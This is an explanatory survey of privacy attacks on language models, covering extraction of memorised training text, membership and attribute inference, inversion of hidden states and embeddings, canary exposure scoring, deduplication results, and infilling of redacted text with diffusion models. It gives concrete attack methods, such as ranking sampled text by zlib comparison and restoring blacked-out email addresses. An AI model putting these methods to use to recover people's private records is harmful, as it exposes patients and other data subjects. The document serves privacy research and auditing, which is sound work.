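# Extracting Training Data and Sensitive Attributes from Language Models

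## What can leak from a language model, and to whom

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each word or fragment that might come next. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, which can include web pages, books, private records and earlier users' conversations. Once the model is in service, people submit more text to it, some of it confidential. Outsiders can sometimes recover both the training text and the text people submit. They can also infer facts about the people in it that the text never states, such as an age or a diagnosis.

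An attacker here is anyone who tries to recover information that nobody gave them, whether a thief, a system administrator or a scientist running an audit. What an attacker can recover depends first on which of the model's numbers they can see.

### One sentence on its way through a model

A line in a clinic's note about an invented patient might read, "Maria Keller, 52, a bus driver, is stable on lithium." A tokenizer first cuts the line into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The embedding layer, a table with one vector (an ordered list of numbers) per vocabulary entry, then supplies the vector for each token. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, a widely used model, has a vocabulary of more than 120,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025, *Depth Gives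 a False Sense of Privacy*).

These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in that model. In each layer a step called attention mixes information from earlier positions into the vector at each position, and a further step transforms every vector on its own. The vector that a layer produces at one token position is a hidden state. By the upper layers, the hidden state at "lithium" can carry information about the whole line up to that point, including the bus driver and the 52. In the notation of Dong and colleagues, slightly simplified, the hidden states at layer $l$ for a text $x$ are

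$$h_l(x) = \psi_l(E(T(x))),$$

where $T$ is the tokenizer, $E$ the embedding layer and $\psi_l$ the first $l$ layers. Nothing in this formula is random. The same line and the same model give the same hidden states, apart from rounding, so an attacker who can run the model can check a guess about the line by computing its hidden states and comparing.

After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Chance usually enters only here. Under greedy decoding the software always takes the most probable token; under top-$k$ sampling it draws at random from the $k$ most probable. It appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. The probability that a whole passage $y_1, \dots, y_n$ comes out after a prompt $p$ is therefore a product, with one factor per token:

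$$P(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid p, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Training fixes the model's weights, which are the rows of the embedding table and the multipliers in the layers. The weights stay the same whichever patient's note the model processes. The model computes hidden states from each submitted text, so they depend on that text whether or not it was in the training data.

For each token, a language model uses its hidden states to compute two vectors for attention, a key and a value. Software often keeps these in a cache to avoid recomputing them for every new word. According to OpenAI's developer guide to prompt caching, its cache can also serve later requests that begin with the same text. OpenAI may keep entries for up to 24 hours on some models, and developers can pay for a minimum of 12 hours on newer ones. The guide says the cache holds encrypted key and value tensors (arrays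 of numbers), not the tokens themselves. However, the tensors are computed from the tokens and may be enough to recover them.

Search systems deliberately store something similar, called embeddings. An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, made for instance by averaging the vectors at all its positions. To search its notes by meaning, a clinic stores one embedding per note and looks for the notes whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

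### What an attacker might want

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its old notes, including Keller's. The attacker's target is then text from the training data, and any that the model retains is in its weights. Extraction means getting the model to output such text, word for word or nearly so. Reconstruction is the broader term for recovering a near-exact copy by any means, including calculation on the weights.

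Suppose instead that the hospital trained no model, and Keller's doctor pastes the note into a chat service for a summary. The target is now text that a user has just submitted. The weights hold no trace of it, but the hidden states, the cache and the summary all depend on it. Inversion means recovering the original wording from any of these, or from a stored embedding.

An attacker may also want a fact about a person rather than the exact text. Keller's note names no diagnosis, but it mentions lithium, a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, and an insurer or an employer would need only that. Attribute inference means guessing such a property of a person or a text more accurately than base rates allow. Attackers often use a probe, a small model trained to predict the property from hidden states or embeddings. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of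 Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) reserves the term for inferring sensitive attributes of training records that the attacker already partly knows. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, use it for deductions from ordinary text, as when a user gives a model text about a bystander and asks it to work out where that person lives. In this case the attacker uses the model as a tool, and the bystander may never have used a language model.

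Membership inference means determining only whether Keller's note was in the training data. Even a yes-or-no answer can disclose sensitive information. If the hospital trained its model only on psychiatric patients' notes, a yes reveals most of what the note itself would. NIST gives the similar example of a medical study of people with a rare disease.

Researchers have not studied these targets equally. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 privacy papers from 2016 to 2025 and classed 92 per cent as work on memorised training data or on cryptographic protection of chats. The remaining 8 per cent covered attribute inference, leaks through autonomous agents, and the piecing together of scattered public facts.

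### Who sees what

A user of a chat service sees only sampled text, though they can usually draw as many samples as they have time and money for. A developer using the same provider's API may see more. OpenAI's API reference lists an option to return token log probabilities with the text, which gives developers values that a chat user could only estimate through repeated sampling. Caching can also leak information between customers. OpenAI warns developers that a user could submit candidate prompts, look for signs of a cache match, and learn that someone had sent the same content before. It suggests a separate cache key for each customer.

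Someone who downloads a model's weights can do far more to probe its training data than someone who uses it through a commercial service, but the download gives them no access to other people's chats. They can compute the exact probability the model assigns to any passage, inspect hidden states at every layer, and run the model without the service's filters or a provider counting their queries.

A server that runs some of the layers is in the reverse position. Because large models strain single machines, one proposal, collaborative inference, keeps the early layers on the user's device and sends only hidden states to a remote server, which computes the rest. This is meant to keep the text on the device, but the server still receives a vector for every token of Keller's note, and in some designs it also holds the full weights. Dong and colleagues put a safety auditor in a similar position,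 as a third party that receives hidden states to detect factual errors or misuse, perhaps without seeing the weights. In both roles they assume a "curious but honest" attacker, who follows the agreed procedure but stores what passes through and analyses it later, without the victim noticing.

Anyone who holds the stored vectors, such as a company that hosts the clinic's search index or someone who steals it, has one embedding per note but not the text of the notes.

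The provider of the chat service needs none of these techniques, because it received Keller's note in plain text. If it keeps the conversation and then suffers a breach, or a court orders disclosure, the note is exposed without anything leaking from the model. Mireshghallah and Li consider such routes more pressing than memorisation. Changing the model's weights or hidden states would not prevent such disclosures, which depend on retention policy and ordinary security.

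### What holds an attacker back

Five limits matter most for real attackers. The first is their access to the model, which ranges from sampled text alone to weights and hidden states. The second is their prior knowledge, such as the first half of the note or the patient's age and job. Third, queries cost money and attract notice, so most attackers have a query budget, which is the number of attempts they can make. Fourth, attackers need labelled examples to train a probe, such as vectors paired with known diagnoses, and these are hard to get for medical data. Fifth, they may not have enough computing power to carry out a search that would succeed in principle.

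The security literature uses colours as shorthand for some of what an attacker knows and can do. NIST defines a white-box attacker as having full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and a black-box attacker as having little beyond the ability to send queries. Grey-box covers everything in between. Others use the terms more loosely. Dong and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has the model's weights, even with no knowledge of what users write. Successful "white-box" attacks in two papers may therefore rely on quite different knowledge and access.

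The limits also interact. A hidden state might completely determine Keller's diagnosis and still be useless to someone with ten labelled examples and a laptop. For this reason, some researchers measure usable information, which is what a given class of predictors can learn, rather than all the information present in principle.

### What anyone could have guessed

If an attacker correctly says that Maria Keller has bipolar disorder, the model has not necessarily leaked anything. If nine in ten of the clinic's patients on lithium have that diagnosis, anyone who knows that a patient takes lithium can guess bipolar disorder and be right nine times in ten without using the model. Survey statisticians have filled gaps in their data this way since the 1970s. The method, called imputation, chooses the value $t$ of a missing field that maximises $P(t \mid v)$, where $v$ is the known fields of the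 record. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, therefore score an attack by how much better the attacker does with the model than without it.

That gap shows whether the model helped the attacker. To find out whether Keller was harmed by having her own note in the training data, one has to run the same attack on patients whose notes were left out. The results can differ because an attacker may learn how drugs and diagnoses go together from a model trained on thousands of other people, and can apply that to Keller even if her note was never used. Some researchers call this science and see no privacy violation in it. Jayaraman and Evans object that this holds only if the attacker already knew the statistics. They endorse the computer scientist Graham Cormode's view that a model that makes guesses about a person more accurate is a privacy risk whether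 or not that person was in the data. The disagreement matters because differential privacy limits only the harm that comes from including Keller's record. It guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a set factor.

*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) concludes that reproducing a clinical note word for word endangers privacy only where the words are both clinically revealing and specific to the patient. "No known drug allergies" appears in many notes, so reproducing it reveals little about any one patient. Lithium can damage the kidneys, so any model with medical training will give a fair probability to "check kidney function" after "stable on lithium", whether or not it was trained on that patient's note.

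The usual remedy is a matched control, which is text of the same source, format and length as the text under test but known not to have been in the training data. Notes that the clinic wrote after the hospital assembled its training set would be a natural choice. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026), on models of electronic health records, applies the idea to whole patients by comparing reconstruction for those in the training data with reconstruction for those held out. Good controls can be hard to find because doctors copy passages from old notes into new ones, so a note written after the cut-off may contain sentences that were in the training data.

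### Memorised is not the same as extractable

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, describe memorisation as an unusually high probability for a specific training text, which indicates that the weights hold information about it. Extraction also requires the model to output the text. An example with invented figures shows that a memorised text can still be impractical to extract. Suppose the model gives 50-token passages from notes comparable to Keller's, but outside the training data, a probability of about 0.2 per token, or roughly $10^{-35}$ for a whole passage. If a passage of the same length from Keller's note gets 0.5 per token, its probability is about $10^{-15}$. That is twenty orders of magnitude above the controls and hard to explain except by memorisation, but producing the passage by sampling would still take about $10^{15}$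 attempts on average. At 0.99 per token, it would appear in about three attempts out of five.

A failed extraction is poor evidence that a text was absent from the training data. The model may have memorised the text too weakly for sampling to reproduce it, or the attacker may have used the wrong prompt. An attacker with no particular text in mind can generate a great deal of text, then use membership inference to pick out the pieces that came from the training data, as Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) describe in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*.

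Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that memorisation happens during training, and that when a model emits a training text, whether or not the user intended it, the output is a symptom of something already in the weights. They are replying to the objection that the text comes from the prompt rather than the model. The economist Tyler Cowen made this objection when he mocked the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, arguing that one can find any article on a toothpick, given sufficiently precise instructions for measuring and translating it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) adds that if a text comes out under some prompts and not others, this shows only that some prompts make it easier to decode.

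Cowen's objection holds for some prompts. A capable model will repeat a paragraph when asked, but the prompt then supplied every word. Testing prompts on matched text that the model was not trained on distinguishes this from extracting training data. A prompt that contains the answer works just as well on that text, while one that gives only the opening words, as with Keller's note, does not.

Cooper and Grimmelmann also distinguish the model from the system around it. A hospital could add a filter that blocks any output containing a patient's name, and users of its chat page would never see Keller's note again. But the filter would not change the weights, and anyone with a copy of them could run the model without the filter.

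## Extracting memorised training text by prompting

The simplest way to extract memorised text is to give a model a prompt and read what it produces. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, and various co-authors developed the main methods between 2018 and 2022. They attacked models that only continue the text they receive. Commercial chat models, which developers also train to refuse some requests, require different attacks.

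### Planted secrets and the exposure score

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a small language model, with about 600,000 weights, on five megabytes of financial news to which they had added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120." When they prompted the trained model with the sentence up to "078-", it supplied the remaining digits, even under greedy decoding.

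Carlini and colleagues call a planted secret of this kind a canary. A model may have memorised a canary even if it fails to complete it, and the canary's probability is hard to interpret on its own. Any decent model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than a string of random words, regardless of which was in its training data. So they compared each canary only with other strings that could have filled the same slot.

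Take a random nine-digit number after the words "The random number is". There are $10^9$ candidates. The tester computes the probability of each one, sorts them from most to least probable, and notes the rank of the number that was really in the training data. With $\mathcal{R}$ for the set of candidates, the exposure of the canary is

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2 \text{rank}.$$

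A nine-digit canary at rank 1 has the maximum exposure, $\log_2 10^9$, or about 29.9 bits. At rank 1,000 it has about 20 bits. Halfway down the list, where a typical canary would be if the model had learned nothing about it, it has 1 bit. An attacker without the model would need half a billion guesses on average. An attacker with the model can guess in order of probability and needs only as many guesses as the canary's rank, so each extra bit of exposure halves the number of guesses. In the experiment, the planted number, 281265017, ranked first. The second-ranked number, 281265117, differed by one digit and was about a fifteenth as probable.

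A model can fail to output a secret even when the secret has rank 1. In that experiment, the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, but the canary began with 2, so greedy decoding got the first digit wrong. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which plants codes in the data used to fine-tune a model (to train it further on a smaller dataset), measures recovery separately for this reason. It still uses exposure, because the score can show a slight effect of training that does not appear in the generated text. Scores for different formats are not comparable, since a four-digit PIN, for example, cannot score above 13.3 bits even if the model has memorised it perfectly.

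To recover a canary without scoring a billion candidates, Carlini and colleagues treated partial numbers as branches of a tree and always extended the most probable branch so far. For a fully memorised nine-digit canary this took about 100,000 queries. The search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. (Estimates can exceed the maximum of 30 because they come from a curve fitted to a sample of candidates.)

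Carlini and colleagues also tested secrets that nobody had planted. The emails of the Enron Corporation, which a US regulator published during an investigation, contain real credit card and social security numbers. The researchers trained one small model for each employee who had sent such a number, and extracted three of the ten secrets they tested. Memorisation was weaker in Google's Smart Compose, a far larger system that suggests the ends of sentences in emails and learns from billions of word sequences. A canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10 bits, which made it roughly a thousand times more likely than a random phrase of the same format, but still much too improbable for the search to find.

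### Generating text and ranking it

Developers can plant canaries in the training data, but an outside attacker does not know what the data contained. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, worked around this by sampling text from the model and filtering it with membership inference. They attacked GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-weight model that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of public web pages.

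GPT-2 generated 200,000 samples with each of three methods. In the first, it started from an empty prompt. The second also used an empty prompt but began at a high temperature, which flattens the probabilities so that unlikely tokens come up more often. The temperature fell to normal over the first 20 tokens, which varied the openings without diverting the model from a memorised passage once it had begun one. In the third, the model continued the first five to ten tokens of text taken from the web.

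Ranking the samples was harder. Perplexity is low when a model gives each successive token a high probability, but ranking by low perplexity alone brought up text that any model would predict well, such as repetitions of "I love you", the numbers from 1 to 100, and software licences that appear thousands of times online. Carlini and colleagues therefore compared GPT-2's perplexity with a second measure, such as the perplexity of a smaller GPT-2 or the size of the text after zlib compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so it ranks lower under the zlib comparison. A passage that GPT-2 predicts easily but zlib compresses badly is a much better candidate for memorised text.

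The researchers combined three ways of sampling with six scores to produce 18 ranked lists. They checked 100 samples from each, first by searching the web and then by asking OpenAI to look for matches in the training data. Of these 1,800 samples, 604 contained memorised text. The best combination, web prompts ranked using zlib, found memorised text in 67 of its 100 samples, while ranking unprompted samples by perplexity alone found it in 9. The total of 604 is a lower bound, since they inspected only 1,800 of 600,000 samples.

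Most of the extracted samples were mundane text such as news, error logs, licences and lists. But 46 samples named people in text that wasn't news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private people. One sample gave a person's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. Another contained the usernames of six people in a chat that appeared in a single training document. GPT-2 also combined unrelated pieces of memorised text. One sample described a real murder but named a victim of a different shooting as the culprit, so memorised text can harm people even when the output as a whole is false.

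None of the extracted text was secret, because it came from public web pages. The same method would apply to a model trained on a hospital's notes, and the text extracted from that model could be far more damaging.

### Memorisation without overfitting

Before this work, many people assumed that large language models would leak very little of their training data, because researchers associated leaks with overfitting. A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new text. GPT-2 hardly overfitted. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts each token on average, was only about 10 per cent lower on training text than on new text.

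But a model can memorise many passages with little effect on its average training loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a training set has ten billion tokens and a model memorises 10,000 passages of 50 tokens each. That is 500,000 tokens, or one in 20,000. Even if the model's loss on them fell to zero, the average would barely change. Carlini and colleagues also note that the typical training text has about the same loss as new text, while a few have an abnormally low one.

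Rare strings are good candidates for those few. A model can use medical knowledge to predict a kidney test for a patient on lithium, but not to predict the patient's phone number, so training can reduce the loss on the number only by storing something about it. The canary experiments support this account. On small samples of the news data, Carlini and colleagues found that exposure was 3 bits after one pass through the training data and 8 bits after three. It peaked when the model predicted new text best, before overfitting began, and did not rise afterwards. Weight decay and dropout, two standard remedies for overfitting, had no measurable effect on exposure.

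The model had not stored the whole dataset either. Reducing each weight to 8 bits shrank the model to about 0.6 megabytes, while the news data took up 1.7 megabytes even when compressed. The canary could still be extracted from the smaller model. A model too small to hold its training data can therefore keep particular pieces of it exactly, and it is hard to know from outside which ones.

### Completing a known beginning

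Starting from the training data is a more efficient way to measure how much a model has memorised than random sampling, which finds what the model happens to emit. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave models the beginning of a training passage, applied greedy decoding, and counted the passage as extractable if the next 50 tokens (about 25 words in their data) matched the original exactly. Later papers call this discoverable extraction. A hospital could run the test on Maria Keller's note by entering the first half and comparing the output with the second.

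They mainly studied the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion weights and were trained on the Pile, a public dataset. They deliberately chose many passages that occur repeatedly in the Pile, so the percentages show how extraction varies rather than how much of the Pile a model has memorised.

Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. Larger models also predict unfamiliar text better, so the researchers tested whether this explained the result by running the same passages through GPT-2 models, which OpenAI had trained on different web data. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent. Most of GPT-Neo's success therefore came from having seen the passages in training.

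The completion rate also rose with the logarithm of the number of times a passage occurred in the Pile. Models seldom completed passages that occurred only a few times. Given 150 tokens of context, the 2.7-billion-parameter model completed 53.6 per cent of passages that occurred 100 times.

Longer prompts extracted more memorised text. The largest model completed 33 per cent of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65 per cent when given 450. The weights are the same in both cases, so a short prompt can miss text that a longer one would extract. This makes Keller's note harder for outsiders to extract than a published article, because few of them know the first half of the note, whereas someone trying to reproduce the article has hundreds of words to enter. However, an auditor who uses a short prompt may wrongly conclude that the note is safe. Carlini and colleagues suggest that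 services could reduce the risk by limiting the length of prompts, at least until attackers find better methods.

The figures were much lower on a sample drawn evenly from the Pile. The largest GPT-Neo model reproduced the end of a 1,000-token passage 7 per cent of the time, the smallest 4 per cent, and GPT-2 about 2 per cent. From these results, Carlini and colleagues estimate that the largest model had memorised at least 1 per cent of the Pile.

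These regularities hold within a family of models but can fail between families. T5, which Google trained to fill gaps in text, solved its own version of the task on only 3.5 per cent of passages that occurred 100 times, although it was about the same size as the GPT-Neo model that completed more than half. Meta's OPT with 66 billion weights memorised a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. Meta had removed duplicates from OPT's training data, but the data also differed from the Pile in other ways, and Carlini and colleagues could not tell which difference was responsible. The GPT-Neo curve ends at 6 billion weights, so it is not a reliable basis for estimating leak rates in the much larger models of 2026.

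### What removing duplicates achieved

If repetition drives memorisation, developers can try to reduce it by removing repeated text from the training data. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a lot of repeated text. C4, a widely used collection of web text that its makers had already cleaned, contained one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times.

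"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" describes two methods for finding repeated text in training data. The first finds identical strings of at least 50 tokens by sorting the text that follows each position in the dataset, which puts repeated passages next to each other. The second finds nearly identical documents by estimating how many short word sequences they share. Exact matches made up about 7 per cent of the tokens in C4 and 19 per cent in RealNews, a collection of news articles.

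Lee and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the original and the cleaned versions of C4, and sampled 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt. For the model trained on the original, 1.9 per cent of the output tokens belonged to passages copied word for word from the training data. The figure fell to 0.19 per cent when near-duplicate documents were removed and to 0.14 per cent when exact repeats were removed. The models trained on cleaned data were at least as accurate. Deduplication has fewer drawbacks than most privacy measures, and developers adopted it quickly. According to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the developers of every publicly known model larger than GPT-NeoX-20B, except GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, either used some deduplication or disclosed too little to tell.

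Carlini and colleagues tested the same models with prompts from the training data. Among passages that had occurred fewer than 35 times, removing duplicates cut the extractable share from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent. But it made no difference to passages that had occurred more than about 100 times, probably because some copies had been missed. Many duplicates on the web come from templates and differ only in a name, a place or a date. Copied passages in clinical notes pose the same problem when doctors change the details.

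Removing duplicate pages can leave text that is repeated within a page. OpenAI removed duplicate pages before training GPT-2, but one remaining page listed the same Reddit links many times. When prompted with the beginning these links share, the full-sized GPT-2 reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times on that page, while the smallest version reproduced none. Lee and colleagues note that no form of deduplication removes a secret that occurs only once, and they argue that medical records and bank passwords should never be in the training data.

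### Extraction at scale from open models

By 2022, prefix completion suggested that models had memorised about 1 per cent of their training data, yet the attack on GPT-2 had recovered only some 600 passages. The gap may exist because attackers who lack the training data cannot find the right prompts, or because they were already extracting far more memorised text than anyone had managed to check by hand.

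Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that the second explanation was mostly right. They prompted models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens with each model, and automatically searched the training data for matches. They counted a match only if at least 50 tokens were identical. This threshold is conservative, because they found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens in news articles newer than their comparison data.

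For models such as GPT-Neo and Pythia, whose developers had published the training data, Nasr and colleagues searched that data directly. For models whose developers had released only the weights, including LLaMA and Mistral, they assembled nine terabytes of web text and searched that instead. A passage missing from this collection may still have been in the training data, so the figures for these models are lower bounds.

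| Model | Weights (billions) | Share of output tokens in copied passages | Distinct 50-token strings recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0.22% | 591,475 |
| Pythia | 6.9 | 0.55% | 1,281,172 |
| Pythia, deduplicated data | 6.9 | 0.60% | 1,313,758 |
| RedPajama | 7 | 1.44% | 2,899,995 |
| LLaMA | 7 | 0.29% | 627,719 |
| LLaMA | 65 | 0.79% | 2,934,762 |
| Mistral | 7 | 0.52% | 1,322,674 |
| Falcon | 7 | 0.07% | 101,585 |
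| OPT | 6.7 | 0.09% | 108,787 |

The strings overlap, so one long passage can account for many of them. Even so, an attack that needs no knowledge of the training data recovered hundreds of thousands or millions of strings from most of these models.

Mistral yielded 13 times as many strings as Falcon, though the two models are about the same size. The nine terabytes of text included part of Falcon's training set, which should have made matches for Falcon easier to find, so the gap is unlikely to come from the text resembling Mistral's training data more closely. Length of training also seems to matter. Meta trained LLaMA for longer than is efficient for a model of its size and OPT for less time than is efficient, and LLaMA leaked much more.

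The version of Pythia trained on deduplicated data leaked slightly more training text than the standard version, whereas Lee and colleagues had found that deduplication reduced leakage tenfold. Part of the reason may be that removing only near-identical documents leaves in passages that recur inside otherwise different documents.

Nasr and colleagues also compared random prompting with prefix completion on the same set of passages from the Pile, using GPT-Neo 6B. Prefix completion recovered 5,010 passages and random prompting recovered 2,417, with 1,799 in both groups. After several hundred billion tokens of output, random prompting had found 36 per cent of the passages that prefix completion found, plus 618 that prefix completion missed. An auditor who relies on prefixes will therefore find most, but not all, of the passages an outsider could extract by generating output on this scale.

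Which model yields more training text can depend on how many queries the attacker makes. Pythia 1.4B at first yielded more distinct memorised passages than GPT-Neo 6B. With more queries, it began to repeat the same passages, and GPT-Neo overtook it. After generating 500 times as much output as in the table, GPT-Neo had yielded more than 30 million distinct passages. A test with few queries may therefore pick the wrong model as the safer one.

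### Choosing among guesses

Suppose an attacker knows the beginning of a particular passage and wants the rest. Greedy decoding gives only one continuation, which may be wrong at a single token. The attacker can instead sample many continuations, and membership scores ought to help in choosing among them.

Al Sahili and colleagues tested whether more elaborate scores identify memorised text better than the model's own probability does. They took 1,000 passages of 100 tokens from a public benchmark and prompted GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion weights, with the first 50 tokens of each. They drew 20 continuations per passage and ranked them by each of 11 scores. The continuation with the highest probability was correct 50.8 per cent of the time. The best of the more elaborate scores was correct 51.0 per cent of the time, and several did worse. On 15,000 passages, the best score was again only 0.2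 percentage points better than probability.

The scores helped somewhat more with a second task, deciding whether the chosen continuation was correct. Plain probability ranked a correct continuation above an incorrect one in 83 per cent of random pairs. Comparing the continuation's probability with and without the known beginning raised this to 88 per cent, a modest gain for an attacker. False positives remain a problem, and keeping them rare requires a threshold set with calibration data that an attacker may not have.

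The benchmark's makers chose passages that are fairly easy to extract, each of which occurs once in the Pile. The success rate of one in two therefore measures how well the ranking works on such passages, not the risk for an ordinary document, and it does not contradict the finding that models rarely memorise text they have seen once.

Fine-tuning is a more worrying case. Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on Enron emails, 2,000 of which contained a phone number they tried to recover. Given the text before each number, greedy decoding produced the correct digits for 33.5 per cent of the numbers that appeared once in the data with Llama-3.2-1B, and 44.8 per cent with Qwen-2.5-1.5B. For numbers that appeared five times, the rates were 73.6 and 94.4 per cent. A hospital that fine-tunes a general model on its own notes faces much the same risk, although an attacker would still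 need the text that comes before the secret.

### What a fixed prefix misses

Prefix completion is convenient, and most later studies use it. It can misstate the risk in both directions.

Counting an extraction as successful only if the output exactly matches the expected continuation is a strict standard. Carlini and colleagues examined passages that occurred thousands of times in the Pile but that GPT-Neo 6B failed to complete by this standard. Many of the outputs differed only trivially from the original. Some outputs also matched a different training document than the expected one. For passages with 100 copies, 15.8 per cent of outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6 per cent occurred somewhere in the training data.

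Small changes to a prompt can also have large effects. GPT-2 gives 25 correct digits of pi after "3.14159" and 799 after "pi is 3.14159". In the attack on GPT-2, the short web snippets that had led to 273 memorised samples did not reliably reproduce them. Nearly all of the samples came back when Carlini and colleagues supplied all the text up to the start of the memorised part. An attacker can also recover partly memorised text by supplying a fragment of it. The medium-sized GPT-2 produced four more of the Reddit links when the prompt included the six random characters at the start of each link and the search was more thorough.

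The opposite error arises when the prompt contains clues to the answer. A name at the top of an email makes the address at the bottom easy to guess, even if the model has never seen it. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which such clues inflated estimates of memorisation.

### Diffusion language models

Except for the one on T5, the attacks described so far exploit models that write from left to right. Developers train diffusion language models by hiding a random share of the tokens in each training text and having the model restore them. To write, the model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order, using the text on both sides.

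Luo and colleagues worked out how the number of steps affects extraction. Suppose the model has to restore a set of blanks in $N$ steps, and let $\Delta_k$ be the positions it fills at step $k$. It fills all the positions in one step independently, using only the tokens visible before that step, $x_{\text{vis}(k)}$. The probability that it restores the whole passage exactly is then

$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{N} \; \prod_{i \in \Delta_k} P\big(x_i \mid x_{\text{vis}(k)}\big).$$

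If the model fills two blanks one after the other, the second choice can use the first, which isn't possible when it fills both in one step. Luo and colleagues assume that extra correct context never makes a correct token less likely, so for a fixed order of filling, splitting the steps more finely never lowers $p$. Ordinary language models use the special case of writing one token at a time from left to right. Developers like diffusion models because they can fill many blanks at once, and on this analysis the faster settings also leak less. Luo and colleagues found that, given the same prefixes, diffusion models revealed substantially less personal data than ordinary ones.

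Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, object that a prefix test restricts the attacker unnecessarily. A diffusion model can use text from anywhere in a document, so an attacker would supply whatever parts they have. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on 10,000 texts from the Pile and revealed 50 of the 100 tokens in each test passage. With the first 50 visible, LLaDA restored 0.18 per cent of passages exactly. With 25 visible at each end, it restored 0.41 per cent. The second rate is more than twice the first, but both are very low, and five rounds of fine-tuning had made memorisation more likely than usual. When the visible tokens were scattered at random, LLaDA got 56 per cent of the missing tokens right but restored only 0.37 per cent of passages in full, so counting correct tokens would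 greatly overstate the leak.

Their strongest result is that a diffusion model can restore redacted text from its training data. Suppose a court orders the hospital to publish its notes with names and phone numbers blacked out. An attacker who has the published notes and a diffusion model trained on the originals can replace the black bars with blanks and let the model fill them in. After fine-tuning on Enron emails, LLaDA restored 40.5 per cent of email addresses exactly, and 47.3 per cent with at most two wrong tokens. Before fine-tuning, it restored 1.4 per cent, so the addresses came from the training data and not from guesswork.

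This does not make diffusion models leakier than ordinary ones. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an ordinary model, on the same emails, and it completed 35.9 per cent of the addresses from the preceding text alone. The figure rose to about 50 per cent when the attacker also used the text after the gap, by drawing 16 candidate addresses and keeping the one that made the whole passage most probable. As Wang and Asokan argue, the prefix test understates the risk from diffusion models, but the ordinary model still leaked more addresses when the attacker used the text on both sides of the gap.

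Wang and Asokan also recovered prompts from answers. After fine-tuning on pairs of questions and responses, LLaDA exactly reproduced 3.4 per cent of the questions from the responses alone. Wang and Asokan see a danger to users who put sensitive questions to such a model. But they tested it on pairs from the fine-tuning data, so the result shows that the model had memorised some questions, not that an attacker could work out a new user's question from the reply.

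Further training on ordinary instructions and answers did not remove what the model had memorised. Recall of email addresses fell, but that of phone numbers stayed about the same or rose slightly in three of the four tests. Wang and Asokan tentatively suggest that the new training partly overwrites email addresses because they resemble ordinary language, while strings of digits survive because they don't.

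## Telling memorisation from prediction, and counting the cost of extraction

When a model outputs a training text word for word, it may have memorised the text, but it may also have predicted it or copied it from the prompt. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues showed how misleading a careless test can be. They asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, to repeat 50-token passages exactly. It repeated 70.1 per cent of 3,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data, but it also repeated 70.6 per cent of 3,000 passages from entries written after its training data ended, so the first success rate is not evidence of memorisation.

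Prompts can also supply an answer less obviously. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) counts a text as memorised if a computer search finds a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. Using a slightly relaxed version of this rule, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt that makes Llama 2 13B produce a 17-token saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But they also found a 22-token prompt, containing several of the answer's own words, for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after Meta had trained the model. Passing this test therefore doesn't prove that the model memorised Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

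### Scoring a known text in one pass

It is better to start by measuring how likely the model is to generate the text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) splits a training passage $z$ as in prefix completion, usually into a 50-token prompt and a 50-token target. The probability of generating the target, $p_z$, is the product of its token probabilities, each conditioned on the true text before it. $p_z$ depends on both the model's weights and the sampling method, $\phi$.

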